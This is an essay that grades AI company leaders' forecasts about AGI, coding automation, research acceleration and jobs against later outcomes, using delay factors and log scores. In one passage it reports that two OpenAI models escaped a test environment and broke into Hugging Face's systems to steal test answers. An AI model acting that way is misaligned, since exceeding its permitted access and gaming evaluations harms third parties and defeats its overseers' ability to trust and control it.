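Someone who predicted AGI before there was money in it was probably not trying to sell anything. The clearest example is Shane Legg, who at the end of 2009 was a researcher at University College London and had not yet co-founded DeepMind. In a blog post at the time, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that 2025 was the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and that the average of his estimates was 2028. He gave a 90 percent chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He had already been predicting 2025 for ten years. On the skewed curve he later said he used, these figures imply a 50 percent chance by about 2027, close to the 50 percent chance by 2028 that he gave in 2025.

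Legg gave reasons that others could examine. He thought computers would soon be fast enough and that the remaining problem was finding the right algorithms, and he saw useful hints in how the brain learns from rewards. The forecast probably didn't help his academic career. He told a reader that most AGI researchers he knew kept the term out of their papers for fear of being taken for cranks. Legg was already thinking about money, though. *Funding safe AGI*, a forum post about another of his articles from 2009, quotes his proposal for "a kind of AGI VC company", a venture fund that would back several competing teams. But if he had held the date for a decade, he can't have picked it to attract investors to DeepMind.

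The early statements of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are less helpful because neither contains a short timeline. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, but that it was hard to have a strong opinion on whether it was ten or a hundred years away. Amodei was a safety researcher at OpenAI, then a non-profit, when the podcaster Robert Wiblin interviewed him in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). He said he was sure that AGI would come, but talked of working on safety until it did, "whenever that is".

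Their later statements are much more specific. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Three thousand days is a little over eight years. On OpenAI's tenth anniversary he said superintelligence was likely within another ten years, according to The Decoder.

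| Speaker | Before having a company to fund | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2009: most likely in 2025, average 2028 | 2025: 50 percent chance by 2028 |
| Altman | 2015: "probably still somewhat far away" | 2024: possible in "a few thousand days" |
| Amodei | 2017: "definitely will eventually happen" | 2024: "could come as early as 2026" |

Altman's and Amodei's dates became more definite while AI models improved enormously and their companies raised billions of dollars, and either could explain why. Amodei attributes his confidence to the evidence. In The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a transcript of the March 2025 talk in which he made the prediction about code, he says his group at OpenAI noticed in 2019 and 2020 that simple algorithms got better at all kinds of mental tasks when they had more data and computing power. Researchers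 could already measure this on models that cost $1,000 to train, he says. He had Anthropic to promote when he told this story, but the experiments came before the company. The early record is therefore good evidence that all three men thought AGI would matter, but only Legg's part of it is good evidence that he believed a particular date.

### What they can see that outsiders can't

Company leaders know about models that nobody outside has used. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell and that was more capable than anything it had released (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Without the break-in, outsiders might never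 have heard of this model. But Hugging Face noticed the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing, so insiders don't always know what their models are doing.

The gap between what companies and outsiders know may widen. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for keeping such models internal was that releasing them would help competitors.

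Insiders know things that could help them win bets on AI. *When Will We Reach AGI*, an article by Drew in The Information, describes companies scrambling to stop employees from using confidential information on prediction markets, where people can bet on events such as the release of a model. This knowledge is mostly about the near future. Suppose a leader sees each model six months before the public does. That head start covers half the period of a one-year forecast but only a twentieth of a ten-year forecast, where the rest depends on trends that outsiders can study too.

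Knowing the technology also doesn't make someone good at forecasting. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a comparison of five groups of forecasters by a careers charity, says company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. But it also says they lack forecasting expertise, have reasons to hype their work and have been too optimistic in the past. AI researchers in general underestimated progress in a 2022 survey, in which they expected AI to be unable to write simple Python programs until about 2027. It could do so by 2024 at the latest.

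Expecting human-level AI soon isn't a sign of special insight either. In a survey of forecasts about AI progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later (Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*).

### Whether the companies organise themselves around the forecasts

If leaders didn't believe their public dates, they would presumably plan around different ones. When OpenAI announced its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the dates might be quite wrong but added, "This is currently how we plan and organize" (quoted by Redwood Research).

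Daily work at the companies has changed as this would suggest. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 5.7 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code merged at Anthropic. Alex Cloud, a researcher there, wrote in July that a year earlier he had written his own code and asked Claude for suggestions, but that he now gave Claude high-level instructions and it ran the experiments.

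A company that hands this much work to AI clearly thinks AI is useful now. This is weaker evidence about what it expects in 2028, since a company that expected progress to stop next year would still want to use today's models. Sarma and colleagues also point out that automating more of the research might be necessary just to keep progress at its present speed. The companies hold the records that could settle this, such as internal productivity measures. Most of what the public knows comes from staff who have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution.

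### How honest people can lean the same way

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that people who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join AI companies, which explains why company staff disagree with academics even if everyone is sincere. The same selection may happen again when employees decide whether to stay and when companies decide whom to promote. A chief executive may therefore be sincere and have the best available information, but still expect AGI too early.

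Legg noticed the problem in 2009, when a reader asked whether equally knowledgeable people agreed with him. He said the few he had asked had roughly similar estimates, but that this was "quite likely a selection bias", affecting both whom he asked and who bothered to study the subject. The reader also named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that he hoped Tenenbaum was right, but doubted that Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, would help much in building AGI. Legg's judgement may have been sound, but judgements like this can also lead like-minded people to leave out those who disagree.

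Field and colleagues found a similar divide, with academics more sceptical than company researchers that AI could improve itself explosively. Company researchers may know more, or companies may attract people who already believed in explosive self-improvement, and the study can't show which. It probably understates the divide, because even the academics who took part were unusually interested in the idea. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the interviewers found some of them by searching for papers on self-improving AI.

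Insiders may expect fast progress because they know more, or because AI companies hire people who already expect it. One way to tell is to check whether events surprise them. If companies had just hired the people with the most inflated expectations, most of those people should be disappointed as the years pass. Some instead report that progress has been faster than they expected. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote in July 2026 that the speed of progress had surprised her repeatedly, however often she revised her predictions. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that things were going "a lot faster than I had thought even a year ago". Both volunteered these statements to explain why they signed a letter about the pace of AI, so the statements don't show what the typical employee thinks, but they are hard to explain by hiring alone.

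Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the leaders' forecasts shouldn't be ignored even if they lean towards early dates. He told Barfield that Altman and Amodei may be too optimistic, but that if there were even a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, people would spend some time planning for it.

### What the rest of the staff think

The letter that Chan and Kaufmann signed, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. By early August it had 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they don't yet ask anyone to slow down.

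The letter's wording doesn't support counting it as more than a thousand independent votes for short timelines. The relevant sentence is that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" (quoted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). This is a claim about what the companies believe, and "could be close" covers such a wide range of dates that someone who thought AGI was 15 years away could sign. The staff who signed also weren't contradicting their employers, since company leaders Amodei and Pachocki signed too, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, as thezvi notes. The list of signatures also doesn't show how many colleagues declined to sign.

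The comments that 70 signers left are more informative, though only a few mention dates. Michael Tontchev, an engineer at Meta, expected superhuman AI within three to ten years. An anonymous Anthropic employee was frustrated that many outsiders still suspected marketing, when the debate inside the companies was whether AI would be "advancing itself past our control in two years or four". Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but thought it could become so over the next couple of years. An anonymous signer at Meta thought people had exaggerated the hacking skills of the leading models. The anonymous comments are stronger evidence of sincerity because their writers couldn't gain attention or promotion from them, although they may still own company shares.

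The closest thing to a proper survey is an informal one at METR, which tests models but doesn't sell them. One employee's best guess from the results was that about 80 percent of the staff saw at least a 50 percent chance of very capable AI before 2030. This makes it harder to attribute short timelines to the need for investment. It doesn't rule out selection effects, since people who expect powerful AI soon have a good reason to work at METR.

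The comment that AI might escape control in "two years or four" implies 2028 or 2030, later than Anthropic's official forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. Consistent with this, Ryan Greenblatt, who assessed the forecast for Redwood Research in late 2025, wrote that he knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and Clark with timelines that short. His remark, made in a footnote, covered only people whose views he happened to know, and some employees may not have shared theirs. But Greenblatt works on AI safety and discusses timelines with people in the field, so he would probably have met someone who held the official view if it had been common at Anthropic.

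A chief executive's date therefore shouldn't count as the view of thousands of experts, and in this case it may have been the view of two founders. But Greenblatt also thought that many employees expected powerful AI to take "only somewhat longer". If that meant 2029 or 2030, their forecast was a few years later than Amodei's but nearly two decades earlier than that of the typical AI researcher, whose even-odds date in 2023 was 2047. The staff's views weaken the case for Anthropic's date much more than the case for expecting powerful AI fairly soon.

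### Where the three views part

A company leader can make the same forecast about 2027 to attract customers, to win favourable rules or because they honestly believe it. Each of these explanations gives us reason to expect something different to happen afterwards.

| | If forecasts are sales talk | If warnings are a bid for rules | If leaders are sincere and informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Too early, especially for abilities the company sells | Dangers arrive later or prove smaller than leaders warned | Better than outsiders' forecasts, especially a year or two ahead |
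| What makes them change | Fundraising | Pending laws | New results, including disappointing ones |
| When error is costly | Leaders weaken or drop them | Leaders avoid commitments that bind only their own company | Filings, contracts and internal plans match the interviews |

Accuracy alone can't show whether company leaders know more than outsiders. 80,000 Hours notes that every group of forecasters it compared had shortened its estimates in recent years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical estimate for AGI fell from 50 years away to about five in the four years after 2020. Outsiders' estimates thus moved towards those of company leaders, which suggests that the leaders had noticed something early. But the same shift would have happened if the leaders had been guessing and progress had turned out to be fast.

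Seeing what makes a forecast change is more revealing than seeing it stay the same. Legg's steady date suggests that he wasn't adjusting it to suit investors, but it gives little sign of how he would respond to bad news. Leaders could make this easier to judge by also predicting intermediate steps. Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had published no such predictions for early 2026, so he suggested some by working backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. One was that by June 2026, AI would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take an employee two weeks. If a company misses such a step but keeps its final date, it should be able to explain why.

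If leaders repeat a forecast or act on it when being insincere would hurt them, they probably believe it, but this is little help in judging whether the forecast is biased. A leader who sincerely expects AGI too soon will give a regulator the same date and spend the company's money on it.

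## How dated predictions about capability turned out

Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, a period that ended on 10 September 2025. About a month later, Ryan Greenblatt checked the forecast in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He assumed that Amodei had meant only Anthropic's own code, a more favorable reading than all professional software, and still found that the forecast had failed.

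### Ninety percent of the code

Greenblatt's best estimate was that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged, meaning added to code that colleagues use or that the company may deploy. For a minority of teams, the share was around 90 percent. Counting scripts that are run once and discarded, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50, but people don't usually include those when they say how much code an engineer writes. Greenblatt relied on public remarks and private conversations with employees instead of a published count, so his estimate could easily be off by 10 points, but it would have to be off by about 40 for the forecast to be correct.

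Amodei described the result differently. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, and that people thought his forecast had failed because the company hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. He later told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Journalists reported this answer, but when Benioff asked whether the model was now writing 90 percent of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied "on many teams" and added that it wasn't uniform.

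Anthropic's slowness to admit its mistake bothered Greenblatt more than the missed prediction did. He worried that the company would be just as slow to admit a mistake about powerful AI, even though its plan for reducing the dangers depends on people trusting what it says about its models. He also conceded that someone who listened to the whole exchange with Benioff could have gotten roughly the right idea.

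Greenblatt expected AI to write 90 percent of merged code at Anthropic between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after the forecast. In January 2026, ten months after the forecast, Axios reported that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products. Axios may not have been counting merged lines, so the true date could be later, but by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the merged code.

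The delay factor is the time an event took divided by the time the forecaster predicted it would take. A forecast of three to six months implies a best guess of about 4.5 months, so if the event took ten months, the delay factor is 2.2. If Anthropic didn't reach 90 percent until November 2026, the factor is 4.4.

The share of code that AI writes elsewhere is harder to determine. A commenter under jessicata's list of predictions expected it to be highest at companies that produce routine software built from standard patterns, and lower at those building something new. OpenAI's published figures measure effort instead of lines of code. According to OpenAI, coding agents in its research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in mid-August 2026, and 5.7 by November. AI is clearly doing much of the programming at two leading companies. But Amodei never defined "the code",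 and whether AI writes 90 percent of it worldwide depends on that definition.

Reaching 90 percent is also less significant than it sounds. Greenblatt guessed that it would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. One reader objected that this could be true only if the quality of Anthropic's merged code had fallen a lot.

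### What the miss costs in bits

Forecasters often grade predictions with a log score, which is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

score = log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

A forecaster who was certain of the right answer scores 0, and everyone else scores below 0. Amodei gave no probability, but Greenblatt suggested reading him as 65 percent confident that AI would write 90 percent of the code within six months. AI did not write that much, an outcome to which this reading gives a probability of 35 percent. The other rows below are illustrations.

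| Forecaster | Chance given to "not within six months" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A sceptic | 80% | −0.32 bits |
| Amodei, as Greenblatt reads him | 35% | −1.51 bits |
| Someone almost sure that it would happen | 1% | −6.64 bits |

The sceptic scores about 1.2 bits better than Amodei. Greenblatt, who had expected Amodei's forecast to fail, guessed that he would have won "a little over 1 bit".

A gap of 1.2 bits means that the sceptic gave the actual outcome 2.3 times as much probability as Amodei did. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now think it about 70 percent likely that the sceptic is the better guide. That's a modest change, but three misses of the same size would raise the figure to 92 percent. The bottom row shows the risk of confident language, since one failure at 99 percent scores worse than four failures combined at Amodei's 65 percent.

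### Agents came late and discoveries came early

Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed. A "might" can't strictly be missed, but Altman was presumably telling readers what to expect, and OpenAI's own records suggest that the change came late. At the start of 2026 the typical OpenAI researcher still used coding agents only modestly. The total running time of agents in the research organisation didn't exceed human labour until June, about 17 months after Altman's essay. By that standard the delay factor is 1.4 at one of the workplaces most eager to use agents, and it must be higher at most others.

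Altman's other prediction did better. He said in mid-2025 that systems that can work out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) gave a more cautious forecast that November: the company expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

Both forecasts came true, OpenAI's much sooner than it had predicted. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. In September it also seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of the field's most famous open questions, though Todd notes that validating the result could take several years. If the hundreds of solved problems count as "more significant discoveries", they took about 11 months instead of the 26 OpenAI had allowed, a delay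 factor of 0.4. This overstates the error a little, because OpenAI gave a date by which it felt confident, and its best guess may have been earlier.

If company forecasts are sales talk, we would expect companies to predict the abilities they sell too early. OpenAI sells AI for research, yet its models made discoveries sooner than it forecast. One case can't refute the sales-talk view, and these discoveries were in mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer. But the words "very small" in OpenAI's forecast show that it doesn't always exaggerate.

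### Dates that kept moving

Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year, and otherwise "next year for sure". jessicata graded the first forecast mostly false, adding that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. The second forecast's deadline is less than four weeks away, and it fails by Musk's own definition because models are still worse than people at some tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in tests METR published in November.

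If "for sure" means 99 percent, Musk is about to receive a 6.6-bit penalty under logarithmic scoring. Both times he gave a date, it was about a year away, even though his definition was stricter the second time.

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted in 2025 that AI would be able to act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026. The best measure of this is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. That is remarkable progress from about one hour in March 2025, but it falls short of Suleyman's prediction. Mark Zuckerberg's forecast that AI would write most of the code for Meta's coding-agent projects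 also came due around late 2026. It is probably right, given what happened at Anthropic, but the evidence is internal to Meta. The AGI forecasts by Altman, Legg and Hassabis don't come due until 2028 or later.

Cautious people also get dates wrong. Geoffrey Hinton now calls his own estimates of AI's dangers a wild guess, but in 2016, when he worked for Google, he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. By 2021, AI could match specialists at some narrow tasks, such as spotting one disease on one kind of scan, but it couldn't do a radiologist's whole job.

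### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its research-intern goal, based on its own definition of an intern, which sets no minimum success rate for the system.

OpenAI's published success rates may be inaccurate because an AI classifier judged whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. If those tasks were more often failures than successes, the published rates are too high.

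In November OpenAI reported that in October its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model (Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

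OpenAI can reasonably say that it met its goal, because supervisors expect to help interns, and a human intern who needed help with more than half of all half-day tasks might still be useful. It would be equally reasonable to expect an intern to finish, without help, most tasks that take a few days, and by that standard OpenAI missed its goal. Because OpenAI announced a target and warned that it might fail, the result is better evidence about its planning than about its honesty.

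The next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is harder. OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" but that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what its agents wrote in 2026. In late 2025, Greenblatt gave even odds that research engineering at the leading company would be fully automated by around the start of 2032. More recently, Todd extended a trend in Anthropic's internal data and found that AI might do nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027 (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

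OpenAI could also miss the date on purpose. It paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It says it will slow down or stop again if it can't make a system safe. A scorer should treat a safety delay differently from a misjudgement about what AI can do.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 is still open, but in late 2025 Greenblatt provided a way to check it early. He assumed that a powerful AI system would finish training in March 2027 and worked out what should happen before then. To do this, he took the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI reaches this level in September 2027, and shortened its timeline to about 60 percent of its original length. Anthropic ought to have expected the resulting milestones for 2026, though it never endorsed them. According to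 Redwood Research, Greenblatt based his own forecast mostly on existing trends, and he expected progress to be three or four times slower than the milestones.

| Measure | Needed for powerful AI in March 2027 | Greenblatt's own forecast for the end of 2026 | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of research engineers | Almost 3 times by June 2026, 5 times by September | 1.75 times | About 12 times for staff at Anthropic, by their own informal reports |
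| Tasks inside AI companies that AI completes at least half the time | Two weeks long by June, many months by September | Nearly a day long | 46% success at two to four hours (OpenAI) |
| METR's time horizon | About 160 hours by June | 16 hours | Up to 27 hours |
| Writing inference code | Usually succeeds by June | None given | 25% success (OpenAI) |
| Large programs from scratch | A Rust compiler by October or November | None given | 17 of 25 test programs rebuilt perfectly at least once |
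| Research engineering | Fully automated by December | Even odds by 2032 | Not automated |

The 160 hours come from Greenblatt's rule of thumb that AI can handle tasks about half as long inside a company as on METR's tests. Two weeks of work is 80 hours, so a model would need a METR time horizon of about 160 hours to do it.

On METR's tests, AI has improved faster than Greenblatt forecast but fallen far short of the milestones. He expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days, but Kinniment and colleagues found it doubling about every 110 days. At that rate, models will reach a time horizon of 160 hours around August 2027, 14 months after the milestone date.

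*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that mistakes in estimating how long people need for the tasks could move the horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and some of the early growth was easier than the chart made it look.

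AI is much less reliable at the work companies give it than on METR's tests. OpenAI's agents succeed slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, far short of the 27 hours estimated from METR's tests. If Greenblatt's rule of thumb held at OpenAI, they would manage tasks of about 13 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the same comparison at 80 percent success and finds that estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam says the gap is growing. METR's tests are mostly self-contained, while work inside a company involves unwritten requirements and other people's code. On this evidence, Greenblatt's forecast of nearly day-long tasks by the end of 2026 was too optimistic.

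Programs written from scratch are closer to Greenblatt's milestones. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reported in July on MirrorCode, a test in which AI has to rebuild existing programs. At least one run was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs, and four more programs had runs scoring above 99 percent. One perfect run among several doesn't mean that AI usually succeeds, and a Rust compiler is a very large program, but the milestone was still three months away.

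### A laboratory that is speeding up

The biggest surprise of 2026 was how much AI had accelerated AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. A small team reached these conclusions after 11 weeks of studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

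Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each source has been contributing one unit of progress a year. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, better methods must contribute three units instead of one to raise the total from two to four.

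Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and also computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times to allow for uncertainty about the first step. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final estimate is about ten times. That is close to the 12 times Anthropic's staff informally report, and twice the September milestone.

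METR's "twice as fast" estimate is much less certain than it sounds. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders who look only at released models can still argue that progress has been steady since 2024 apart from one jump.

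Anthropic's date will probably pass without powerful AI. The forecast requires AI that can do nearly all of AI research, and models remain weak at the parts that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Even a simple extrapolation of the speed-up at Anthropic, which assumes no obstacles, puts full automation of AI research in late 2027, after the forecast would be resolved under Greenblatt's criteria at the start of July.

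The forecast could still miss by much less than critics expected. If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2028, it would have taken 45 months instead of the predicted 24, or about 1.9 times as long. Greenblatt gave the forecast a 6 percent chance and was probably right to doubt the date, but he underestimated other things, including how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. He expected it to reach a rate of about $100 billion a year by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic reached that by July 2026.

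### How other forecasters did

Todd compared AI company leaders' forecasts with those of the public, AI researchers and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events. The company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while the other groups expected slower progress than occurred. Todd also included his own forecasts. He took part in a forecasting panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members.

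| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annual rate of revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
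| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 (median) | September 2026, if the solution is validated |

If the September solution holds up, the researchers' error on mathematics is by far the largest, at about 28 years. Even *AI 2027*, whose authors many people considered extreme, underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

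Todd thinks his forecasts were too slow because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When a test is new, going from 2 percent to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so a model with a low score can be closer to a high score than it looks.

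Forecasters who followed AI closely did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI helped to analyse a survey in which 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. On a test of open-ended machine-learning problems, they predicted 1.1, where 1 is the level of human experts, and the result was 1.13. They overestimated the result on one programming test, predicting 88 percent when it was 80.9. But they expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a rate of $16 billion a year, and it reached $30.4 billion.

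The forecasters also underestimated how well AI would do in hacking competitions, predicting a score of 62 percent when the result was 82 percent. This was partly because many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which would bring more scrutiny, but the companies published them anyway. People who adjust their forecasts for a company's motives can adjust them in the wrong direction.

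These forecasters had no inside access and weren't raising money for a lab, yet their benchmark forecasts were very accurate. This suggests that predicting the next year of test scores doesn't require running an AI company. The people whom company leaders outperformed in Todd's comparison either followed AI less closely or had to forecast further ahead.

### Delay factors

Todd suggests that reading company leaders' "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have worked well. Most of the forecasts in this table fit the equivalent delay factor of 1 to 3.

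| Forecast | Months given | Months taken | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code (at Anthropic) | 4.5 | About 10 | 2.2 |
| Altman: agents join the workforce (at OpenAI) | 12 | 17 | 1.4 |
| OpenAI: research intern (by its own measure) | 11 | 10 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI: more significant discoveries (in mathematics) | 26 | About 11 | 0.4 |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any single human | 24 at most | Not yet | More than 1.4 |

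The first three rows use conditions inside the forecaster's own company, where the predicted events were likely to happen first, so the numbers would be larger for the whole economy. The event in Musk's row hasn't happened, so its delay factor is only a minimum and rises every month. Leaving such events out would make the leaders look more accurate than they are.

A company could also help to fulfil two of the forecasts in the table, one by telling its engineers to use its own model and the other by writing the definition. None of the forecasts looked much more than two years ahead. Nobody knows whether a factor of 1 to 3 also applies to ten-year forecasts, because the recent ones haven't come due.

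### Why scoreboards disagree

AI Forecast Ledger makes the forecasts look much worse than Todd does. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked only one correct. That was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI's dangers, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The three settled forecasts by company leaders (Amodei, Altman and Musk) were all wrong. Hassabis's forecast of AGI in 5 to 10 years was still pending.

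The Ledger is meant to record the "loudest" predictions about AI, and people usually get attention by predicting something dramatic and soon. These forecasts are also the first that can be checked. A reader who bet against everything on the list would have been right four times out of five without knowing anything about AI. The predictions about 2025 on jessicata's list also mostly overestimated progress, but that list leans towards bold forecasters too.

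Both scoreboards mainly record whether something happened by the deadline. The Ledger gives Amodei's forecast the same mark for being a few months late as it would have if AI had never learned to program. The same forecast is fairly good by Todd's rule of thumb. The two verdicts don't conflict on the facts, and which is more useful depends on the decision. An investor who had to repay a loan in September 2025 needed the deadline to be right, but a university deciding how to teach programming needed to know that the change was coming within a year or two.

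The wrong test can also distort a verdict. The Ledger judged Hinton's prediction by whether the number of American radiologists had fallen, and its verdict passed a check by two AI models. But Hinton had also predicted that AI would read scans better than radiologists, which could be true even if hospitals hired more radiologists.

The largest forecasting errors may never be scored. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025. jessicata correctly marked this false, which gave McLau a penalty of 1.3 bits, though AI seems to have solved such a problem about nine months after the deadline. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of doing so by December 2027, so his penalty will be 3.8 bits if the solution is validated. In that case, the typical researcher in the 2024 survey would probably receive a larger penalty than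 either of them, having not expected AI to solve one until about 2054. But that forecast had no 2025 deadline that anyone could mark as missed.

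## How predictions about jobs turned out, and why some leaders changed them in 2026

None of the AI leaders' best-known predictions about jobs has reached its deadline yet, and some have no deadline. For now, readers can check only whether the economy is moving in the predicted direction, and how fast.

### What the leaders predicted

On 28 May 2025, Axios reported Dario Amodei's warning that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent in one to five years, which means between May 2026 and May 2030. The unemployment prediction is easy to check because the government publishes the rate every month. The prediction about entry-level jobs is harder to check because no official series counts them and Amodei didn't say whether people would lose existing jobs or employers would stop offering new ones.

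Sam Altman did not say when his predictions about customer service jobs would come true. In July 2025 he told a conference on bank regulation that some areas of work would be "totally, totally gone", citing customer support as an example (Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025)). That September he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson he was "confident" that many people who provide support by phone or computer would lose their jobs, according to Roche (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Now Claims AI Will Take Customer Service Jobs*. But he didn't predict mass unemployment at the bank conference, where he said that "no one knows what happens next", that new kinds of jobs would appear, and that people had wrongly forecast the end of work before.

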